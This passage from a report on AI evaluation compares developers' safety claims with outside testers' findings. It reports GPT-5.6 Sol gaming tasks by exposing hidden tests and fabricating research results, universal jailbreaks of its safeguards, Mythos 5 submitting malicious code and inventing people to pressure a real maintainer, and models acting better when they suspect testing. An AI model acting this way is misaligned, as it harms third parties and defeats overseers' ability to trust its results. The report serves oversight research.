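| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Environmental costs | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
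| Privacy | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Financial costs | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Developers and outsiders covered sensitive content more consistently than any other subject. Only 8 per cent of developers' reports mentioned working conditions for the people who label training data and moderate content, and outsiders hardly covered the subject either.

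Outsiders can measure bias by asking a model questions, but only the developer can reliably disclose where the model's data came from, what the model cost, and what labour and infrastructure it used. This includes how many people labelled the data, in which countries and for what pay, and how much computing power the training took. Emissions are hard even for developers to report, because the emissions from a given amount of computing depend on where the data centre is, and some cloud providers will not reveal the location.

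The team interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One, from a company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This person also said the company downplayed bias because of the political climate. Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies reported nothing rather than look bad. Companies pay attention to sensitive content because an offensive answer can embarrass the company selling the model.

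Other interviewees gave practical reasons. They said that several of the seven subjects have no good evaluation, that designing one takes a lot of time, and that some organisations lack the staff. The scores by type of developer support them, because they show that commercial interest can't be the whole explanation for thin reporting. Non-profits, which have little to sell, averaged 0.56 in their release reports, the same as companies. Universities averaged 0.77 and government bodies 0.36.

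Lack of a method is a poor excuse for the decline in environmental reporting, however, because developers used to report on it. Reports on models released in the middle of 2022 averaged 2 or more on this subject, but the average was below 0.3 in each of the first three quarters of 2025. The team also describes reporting on bias as declining, but that trend is less steady, since the average rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter of the data. That quarter covered only 11 models.

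Ten interviews cannot represent the whole industry, and few respondents came from outside Europe and North America. Some of the researchers disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations in the study.

### How much of the method companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on 100 indicators that range from training data to how people use the model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The total score is also an imprecise measure of safety testing. Reuel and colleagues point out that the index has treated risk evaluations only in broad terms, for instance by checking whether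 a developer reports an evaluation of unintentional harm.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed project by many of the same researchers, gathered about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt, the maximum length of the answer, and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At least one such setting was missing for 96.5 per cent of the results. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same thing, the outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of the settings and the developers supplied none.

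The data cover benchmarks in general, so the figures may not hold for dangerous-capability evaluations, which developers sometimes describe at length in their system cards. Some settings may also have been lost when contributors entered the results into the shared database the project uses. But the omissions matter for any test whose score depends on the prompt or the number of attempts.

In the same database, only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark, so readers can rarely check a developer's score against someone else's. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases. Differences in set-up could produce many of these gaps without any bias, but nobody can rule out bias when the settings are missing.

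## What outside testers found in the same AI systems

For a few AI systems, the developer and an outsider have both reported on the same question in enough detail to compare their answers. The earliest cases involve a mathematics benchmark and a hospital alarm. In both, the developer wanted a high score, unlike in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

### A mathematics score and a sepsis alarm

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard unpublished mathematics problems. No other model had solved much more than 2 per cent. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the released model and found that it solved about 10 per cent.

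The two tests differed in ways that can change a score. OpenAI had run a pre-release version of o3 with more computing power on 180 problems, while Epoch ran the public version on a later set of 290. Epoch thought OpenAI might also have used better supporting software. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the public version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's original chart also included a second, lower score close to Epoch's. OpenAI's 25 per cent score was probably accurate, but for a version of o3 that customers could not use.

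OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing this until around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions but, according to Epoch, had verbally agreed not to train on them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders could not check. Epoch still published the lower score, even though it embarrassed OpenAI.

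Epic, a large American supplier of medical records systems, sold a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. A 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by University of Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at their own hospital. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays, and the patient had sepsis in only 12 per cent of those.

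One choice in the analysis could account for most of the gap. The Michigan team counted only scores from before sepsis began. When it also counted scores from the next three hours, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then doctors may already have suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, so an alarm could be useless even if it was accurate. The model also used such orders as an input.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as it expected customers to do. In 2022, after further criticism in the press, Epic released a revised version that used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on doctors' antibiotic orders. It also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it.

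### GPT-5.6 Sol: what the model can do

The fullest recent comparison covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which several outside organisations tested before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the model High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, but below High for AI self-improvement.

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, but Sol repeatedly cheated. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests for grading its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same supporting software. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating attempts.

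| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

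METR's conclusion is compatible with OpenAI's rating but does not confirm it. OpenAI placed the model below High, while METR ruled out only Critical, the level above High. METR also based its judgement partly on OpenAI's own scores, so it was not a separate measurement.

OpenAI and METR also describe the cheating differently. In its summary of METR's work, OpenAI reports the unusually high rate of cheating and the lack of a robust result, but leaves out the three estimates. It suggests that the behaviour may reflect better instruction-following and training meant to make the model more persistent. METR calls cheating and concealing misbehaviour "overt undesirable propensities". Both accounts could be correct, though OpenAI's makes the problem sound like a side effect of improvement. OpenAI did not hide the behaviour, and R&D World quotes its acknowledgement that the model had cheated on tasks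 and fabricated research results.

METR took some comfort from how open the misbehaviour was. OpenAI had detected such incidents internally and shared them, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

The testers mostly agreed about cyberattacks. In OpenAI's main test for the Critical level, the model spent several days searching widely used software for unknown flaws. It found serious leads but did not turn any into a complete working attack on its own. Irregular, an outside security evaluator, also found that the model struggled against well-defended targets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security once it was inside them. AISI cautioned that its simulated networks were simpler than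 real ones, so its tests could not show whether the model was close to Critical.

The two outside testers, AISI and Irregular, differed mostly in wording about how much Sol had improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.5. AISI found it stronger, while Irregular found it equal or slightly stronger. In AISI's tests, Sol completed a 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. In Irregular's tests, Sol solved 19 of 197 problems that required finding and exploiting unknown flaws, against 11 of 205 for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally able and the attempts independent, chance would produce a gap as large as AISI's about 7 per cent of the time, and one as large as Irregular's about 10 per cent of the time.

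In biology, an outsider's tests gave more cause for concern than two of OpenAI's own. In those two tests, on designing or assessing biological molecules, Sol scored 7.6 and 13.7 per cent, below the 30 and 90 per cent, respectively, that OpenAI had set as rough signs of an important change in capability. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found record scores on several expert-level tests. It concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, although the model's judgement and communication were limited. OpenAI's High rating is consistent with that conclusion.

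Outside testers can also get different results from each other. AISI found attempted cheating in 12 per cent of Sol's samples in its cyber tests, slightly less than the 15 per cent it found for GPT-5.5. METR found that Sol had the highest cheating rate of any public model it had tested on its software tasks. METR notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The gap between a developer's results and one outsider's may therefore be no larger than the usual gap between two outsiders' results.

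AISI has also tested models jointly with its US counterpart, CAISI. In July, AISI announced their joint finding that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed leading closed American models in cyber capability. This comparison did not check a figure from the model's developer, and governments have an interest in where a Chinese model ranks.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: whether the safeguards hold

Outside testing made the most practical difference to Sol's safeguards. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round a model's safeguards that work on many different requests. The best one it found succeeded on 10 per cent of a set of cybersecurity tasks in early testing, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

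AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some allowed the model to carry out long tasks, and they did not appear to reduce its abilities. OpenAI reproduced the methods that AISI reported and worked to block them before launch. Four private testing organisations also looked for weaknesses, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found.

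Unlike a criminal, AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the system that checks conversations, and immediate feedback on what the safeguards had flagged. This access made AISI more likely to break the safeguards, so its speed does not show how long a real attacker would need. But OpenAI's figure of zero applied only to one known method. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, so the fixes made particular attacks harder without establishing that the safeguards would resist new ones.

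### The July 2026 incident at the UK institute

In July 2026, AISI compared two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes one of these to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs in total, and the other nine to Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

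AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic agrees that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe. Anthropic thus accepted a damaging finding about its own model, but the finding would have been hard to deny because AISI held the transcripts and people outside both organisations had seen the code.

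AISI had a stake in the explanation too, because it had designed the test, and blaming the model's character would draw attention away from the test's flaws. AISI did report those flaws. It had not built live monitoring for the runs or told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. But AISI also found the behaviour in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake cannot be the whole cause.

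Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so it may have made an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with software simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

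After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The model could evidently recognise the harm when asked, so lack of information doesn't explain the attacks. These were all simulations, however, and a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently than it would with a real person.

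All the models in this experiment except Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, six of the seven, often attacked even though they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think the second explanation may account for part of the improvement. The first would be more flattering to the developer. Under either explanation, a model would behave well in a test, and the difference would show only when it believed nobody was watching.

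The same problem affects AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in tests before release, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In October, Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their reconstruction of the July incident because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the result.

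The October analyses were separate but not fully independent. AISI and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings, and agreed on who could see the unredacted transcripts. AISI was also giving METR the transcripts for a third review.

METR had already indirectly helped uncover another incident. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR's review. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

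### Why these cases do not measure an authorship effect

| System and question | Versions, tools and effort | Developer's result | Outsider's result | Likely reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, mathematics | OpenAI: pre-release version, more computing, 180 problems. Epoch: public version, 290 problems | Over 25% | About 10% | Version and computing power |
| Epic's sepsis model | Epic: its own definition of sepsis. Michigan: 38,455 stays, model not tuned to the hospital | AUC 0.76 to 0.83 | AUC 0.63 | Whether late warnings count |
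| GPT-5.6 Sol, AI research | OpenAI: five sets of research and engineering tasks. METR: software tasks, plus OpenAI's scores | Below High | Below Critical, with no robust figure | METR ruled out only the higher level |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cyberattacks | OpenAI: searches of real software lasting days. AISI: ten attempts per simulated network. Irregular: three sets of tasks | High, below Critical | Able to attack weakly defended networks, limited against strong ones | Little difference |
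| GPT-5.6 Sol, biology | OpenAI: its own tests. SecureBio: pre-release versions with content filters off | High | Substantial help to some people | Little difference |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, safeguards | OpenAI: 700,000 hours of automated search. AISI: repeated rounds with a view inside the safeguards | Best known method cut to 0% | New methods in every round | Blocking known methods leaves others |
| Mythos 5, July incident | AISI and Anthropic: same incident, separate analyses | Severe misconduct | Severe misconduct | Dispute only over why newer models do better |

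The cases cannot be averaged the way Singh and colleagues averaged studies of crime-prediction tools, because one row compares percentages of solved problems, another compares AUCs, and the rest compare judgements. Four of the seven rows also concern the same model, and most of the outside results on it come from OpenAI's system card.

Outsiders often test a slightly different model from the one the developer tested or released. SecureBio examined two pre-release versions of Sol and a third that OpenAI calls "railfree". *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models, but one was an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. A reassuring result for a snapshot may not hold for the finished model. Effort also varies, which can change how capable a model appears.

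The cases are also not a random sample. FrontierMath and the sepsis model are famous because the outside results differed so much from the developers' figures, and matching results would have attracted little attention. The recent safety tests may be biased in the other direction, because developers mostly decide which models outsiders test before release. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released that model in September without sending it to AISI, for the first time. AISI included Mythos 5.1 in its October experiments, too late to affect the release.

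In these cases, outsiders found problems that developers had missed or described more gently, and developers fixed some of them. Outsiders also agreed with some unfavourable ratings that developers gave their own models. The cases cannot show how often outsiders do either.

### A study that would measure it

A direct way to measure the effect would be to assign tests at random. A developer and an outside evaluator would agree on a list of questions about one fixed version of a model, such as whether it can complete a certain kind of attack. A coin toss would decide which team investigated each question. Both teams would get the same computing budget, staff hours, access and safeguard settings, and both would have to publish every result, including any from abandoned tests. Judges would score the work without knowing which team had done it.

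Because the questions were assigned to the teams at random, a consistent difference in scores would come from the teams. But questions vary greatly in difficulty, so this design needs many of them. If scores typically vary by 30 percentage points from one question to another, the comparison would need about 140 questions per team to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points.

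Giving every question to both teams, without letting either see the other's results, would require far fewer questions, because each question's difficulty would affect both scores equally. If the difference between the teams' scores varied by only 15 points from question to question, about 20 questions would be enough. A second outside team should answer them too, because METR's and AISI's results on cheating suggest that outsiders can differ from each other. A gap between the developer and an outside team means little unless it is larger than the usual gap between outside teams.

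This design would measure the gap without explaining it, because the in-house team's knowledge of the model and its interest in a low score could still cancel out. Two further random choices would help to separate them:

- For half the questions, the outside teams would get the developer's notes and tools. If their scores rose, lack of knowledge had been holding them back.
- For half the questions, chosen before testing began, the in-house results would count towards the release decision. If the in-house team found less danger on those questions than on the others, and the outside teams did not, the developer's interest would be the likely reason.

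The second choice would need care, because a company should not ignore a dangerous result just because a coin toss excluded it. The outside teams' results could count for every question, so that no danger went unexamined. This would weaken the experiment somewhat, because the in-house team would know that an outsider might expose an understated result.

Staff who know that researchers are comparing them with outsiders will probably work harder than usual, so the study would tend to underestimate the everyday effect. If participation were voluntary, the companies with the most to hide could also stay out. A small gap between staff and outsiders at the volunteer companies would therefore be weak evidence about the rest of the industry, though a large gap would still be hard to dismiss.

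## Rules fixed in advance and outside review of the developer's evidence

Governments and medical journals let companies keep running trials of the drugs they sell, but they limited what a company can change once a trial is under way and made companies open their data to outsiders. The trials therefore still draw on the developer's money and expertise.

### Trial registration

Researchers register a trial by describing it in a public database, ideally before the first patient joins. The entry lists the sponsor, the treatment, the comparison, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the main measure of whether the treatment worked. It also specifies when the researchers will measure that outcome. They can edit the entry later, but ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American database, keeps every version with its date.

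If a company withholds the results of a disappointing trial, the trial's entry stays in the registry without results, and outsiders can count it as missing. If researchers switch to an outcome that makes the drug look better, anyone can detect the switch by comparing the published article with the entry. A trial of a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of a false success on a single outcome named in advance. If researchers can choose from five unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one false success rises to about 23 per cent.

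The best-known evidence that registration changes results is Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015), which examined 55 large trials supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Each tested a drug or dietary supplement against cardiovascular disease and cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent).

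Kaplan and Irvin considered several explanations for the drop. A new drug is less likely to beat another drug than a placebo, but neither a shift towards comparing drugs with each other nor a decline in industry sponsorship easily explained the drop. Selective publication did not explain it either. BMJ (2015) reported that 88 per cent of the trials were published, though those that found no benefit took slightly longer.

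Of the explanations tested, registration had the strongest link to the drop. But ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so comparing registered trials with unregistered ones is almost the same as comparing later trials with earlier ones. Anything else that changed around then would show the same link. By the 2000s, for example, many heart patients already took statins and better blood-pressure drugs, so a new treatment had less to add. The drop is too large to explain by chance, but nobody can say how much of it registration caused.

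The trials had public funding, and many of the researchers had no product to sell. If registration did cause much of the drop, being free to choose an outcome late can mislead even people with no commercial stake, and it can probably mislead a developer with one too.

Registration also works only if somebody checks the entries. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans. On average, the articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones, and added about five undeclared outcomes per trial. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and 23 of the letters were published. Unreported results are common too. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) looked at 4,209 trials whose sponsors were legally required to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov.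 Sponsors posted results for 41 per cent of the trials within the one-year deadline and for 64 per cent at any time.

### How the US drug regulator checks a sponsor's data

The FDA can enforce a trial plan because it can refuse to approve the drug. Companies usually discuss their decisive trials with FDA staff beforehand. They can also ask for a special protocol assessment, in which the agency examines the full plan, including the doses, the primary outcome and the statistical analysis, and aims to reply within 45 days. If the company and the agency agree in writing, the agency can withdraw from the agreement only if a substantial new scientific issue arises.

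After the trial, the company submits the data for each patient as well as the averages. FDA statisticians rerun the main analysis and try reasonable alternatives, such as a different way of counting patients who dropped out. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals to compare the data with the original records. The European regulator has traditionally relied more on the company's own analyses.

GlaxoSmithKline ran a trial to find out whether its diabetes drug Avandia caused heart problems, and reported reassuring results. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, read hundreds of patients' files and found cases mishandled in the trial, mostly in the drug's favour. Researchers at Duke University then reclassified the deaths and heart attacks from the original records, and in 2013 they reported results close to the company's. Without these patient-level records, nobody could have found the errors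 or established that they made little difference.

This kind of checking is expensive. In the 2025 fiscal year, a company paid about $4.3 million to submit a drug application with clinical data. These fees and annual charges on approved drugs bring in roughly $1.4 billion a year and pay for much of a review staff of thousands. A standard review of a new drug takes about a year from submission, and a priority review takes about eight months. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Astra about two months after releasing it, so a year-long review of the original would finish long after the update had replaced it. Agreeing on a plan takes only weeks, however, and would be much easier to copy.

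### Thresholds that companies can revise

The closest thing in AI to a registered outcome is a threshold that a company publishes before testing, though most thresholds don't name a test or a score.

Halden, the invented developer from earlier, could register a test properly by giving an outsider the plan before testing began. The plan would specify the exact version of the model, the 40 break-in tasks, the number of attempts at each, the computing budget and whether the safeguards would be on. It would also set the number of completed tasks that counts as crossing the threshold, such as 12. Publishing the tasks might spoil them, because later models could train on them. Halden could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the plan, which would let anyone confirm later that the plan had not changed.

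A plan for a danger test also needs to set a minimum level of effort, which drug registries don't require. If Halden registered a single attempt at each task, it could follow its plan and still learn very little. Halden should also be able to add tests later if it labels them as additions, because testers often discover what to worry about halfway through.

Outsiders have occasionally commented on a developer's methods as well as its results. METR made recommendations on how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI could decide which recommendations to follow, and METR later published them with OpenAI's response.

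Companies can also rewrite their thresholds and the promises attached to them. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable, whatever its competitors did. The version adopted in February 2026 dropped that commitment. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of criticisms of the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

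There is a reasonable case for flexibility. People who wrote thresholds a few years ago were guessing which tests would still be informative, and models now score near the maximum on many of those tests. A pause by one developer might also achieve little if the others carried on. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to drop the promise.

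Drug regulators sometimes go back on agreed rules too. In 2013 the FDA withdrew its agreement with the company Amarin, which had designed a trial around lowering triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, after trials of other drugs cast doubt on whether lowering them prevented heart attacks. In that case the regulator decided against the company, whereas Anthropic released itself from an obligation.

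Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to keep adjusting thresholds after models that seem harmless cross them. Sometimes that would be right, because a threshold that harmless models cross was probably badly drawn. But when a company changes a threshold after seeing the result, readers cannot easily tell a correction from the kind of outcome-switching that COMPare found in drug trials.

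The new threshold for AI research has the advantage of including a number. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it if its models' capabilities are improving, or expected to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also be a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its investigation of Anthropic and did not see the confidential evidence. From the published findings, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The speed-up is hard to estimate, but both sides know which number they disagree about. In the dispute over Anthropic's CB-2 weapons threshold, nobody outside the company knew what result would have counted.

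### Reporting standards and full records

A reporting standard sets out what a developer should explain about each test. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed one called STREAM in 2025, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies. It began with chemical and biological tests and includes a three-page template. Developers use it to explain:

- how the test relates to a real threat
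- how they built and marked it
- how they elicited the model's best performance
- how the model scored
- how people scored on the same test
- how they reached their conclusion from the results

Comparing a model's score with human scores can change how the result looks. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the score of about 44 per cent that OpenAI's o3 achieved in 2025 is stronger than it seems on its own.

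STREAM takes little effort to follow, and developers who followed it would report many of the settings they now leave out. But it is voluntary, and developers fill in the template after seeing the results. They also fill it in only for the tests they have decided to report, so a company could follow the standard perfectly for five tests and leave out a sixth.

Handing over complete test records would make such an omission harder. With the full transcripts, a reviewer could recount the successes, look for tasks that failed because of a missing file, and see how many times the developer had run the test. Preparing the records can also reveal problems, as it did when Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident.

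The volume of records makes outside review difficult. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, the first stage flagged 9.2 million for a closer look. One person spending a minute on each would need more than 70 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude review them. An outsider with the same records would also have to rely on AI to search them, and a model might overlook misconduct by a copy of itself. In March 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic use several different models for important reviews of this kind and have people check the models' judgements.

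### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a confirmatory review, an outsider checks the developer's evidence and reasoning without rerunning all the tests. METR has done this for Anthropic since October 2025. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unpublished material, answered questions in writing, gave interviews and supplied a sample of its test data. Four more reviews followed in 2026.

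| Published | Subject | Main evidence | METR's view of the risk | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to questions | Agreed it was very low but not negligible | Models may recognise tests, and little evidence limited what the model could do |
| May | Automated research, February report | The report and some unpublished material | Agreed it was very low | The report's evidence was inadequate |
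| October | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Agreed it was low | Doubts about the method |
| November | Automated research, August report | Private report and extensive internal data | Agreed it was low | Models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

The March review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), is the most detailed. Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic gave METR the five passages it had cut from the public version of the report and a draft critique by its own staff, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR judged all five cuts appropriate, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in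 one of them with little downside.

METR accepted the conclusion but raised eight significant objections and fifteen minor ones. Anthropic had looked for harmful goals largely by putting Opus 4.6 in artificial scenarios, and METR expected the model to recognise that some of them were artificial. METR also knew of less serious misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR was therefore unsure about one of Anthropic's four central claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

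The other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Its report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, though it could not judge how much. METR's review mentions no similar follow-up with the 11 employees who had given the reassuring answer. If there was none, the rechecking could only have made the model look safer.

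In another exchange, Anthropic admitted an error that had made the model look worse. It told METR that an experiment on completing hidden tasks unnoticed had problems with its method, and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable of this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

METR shared its draft on 25 February, two weeks after receiving the report, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. The changes resolved two of the eight significant objections and six of the fifteen minor ones. The objections about recognising tests and about the survey remained. METR published its reviews of both versions, which lets readers see what its comments changed. METR dropped other objections because of information that Anthropic gave only in private, so readers have to trust METR that the answers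 were good.

The review came too late to influence the release of Opus 4.6. METR (2026) said it was more confident in its conclusion partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before release would not have that evidence.

METR's May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), was harsher. It covered the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could lead to a catastrophe by automating research. It found that models had saturated most of the relevant tests and that Anthropic's case again rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because its own later tests indicated that the model could not do this kind of research, and nobody had publicly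 reported the model automating a key field. Anthropic was therefore probably right about Opus 4.6, but its method could easily fail on a more capable model.

For the lighter October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had much more material for the November review, which was part of a larger investigation with wide access to the company's data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

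Differences between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report help explain the disagreement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used the private figures to work out that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was accurate on its own central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two, a number that mattered. Only someone with the private version could have noticed the omission. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states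 that METR could not share everything it saw, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all four reviews. This could mean that Anthropic judges risk well, or that a reviewer who depends on a company's evidence tends to reach a similar conclusion to the company's. We can't tell which from four reviews of one developer. METR's objections are better evidence of its independence, because several embarrassed Anthropic and METR published them even when Anthropic could have blocked publication.

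### Tests that nobody ran

A confirmatory review can catch a miscounted survey or a weak argument, but it can't reveal what a test would have shown if the developer never ran it. Suppose ten tests could reasonably bear on whether a model is dangerous, only one of them would expose the danger, and the developer runs six without knowing which one matters. The developer then has a 40 per cent chance of missing the danger, and a reviewer can't reduce that chance by checking the six results, however carefully. A developer that suspects which test would go badly can make the chance much higher by leaving it out.

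The same applies to weak tests by a developer. METR noticed some of these. For example, it pointed out that Anthropic had not measured how well Opus 4.6 could hide its reasoning after being trained to do so. But METR could only recommend that experiment, whereas the FDA can refuse to approve a drug until the company runs another trial.

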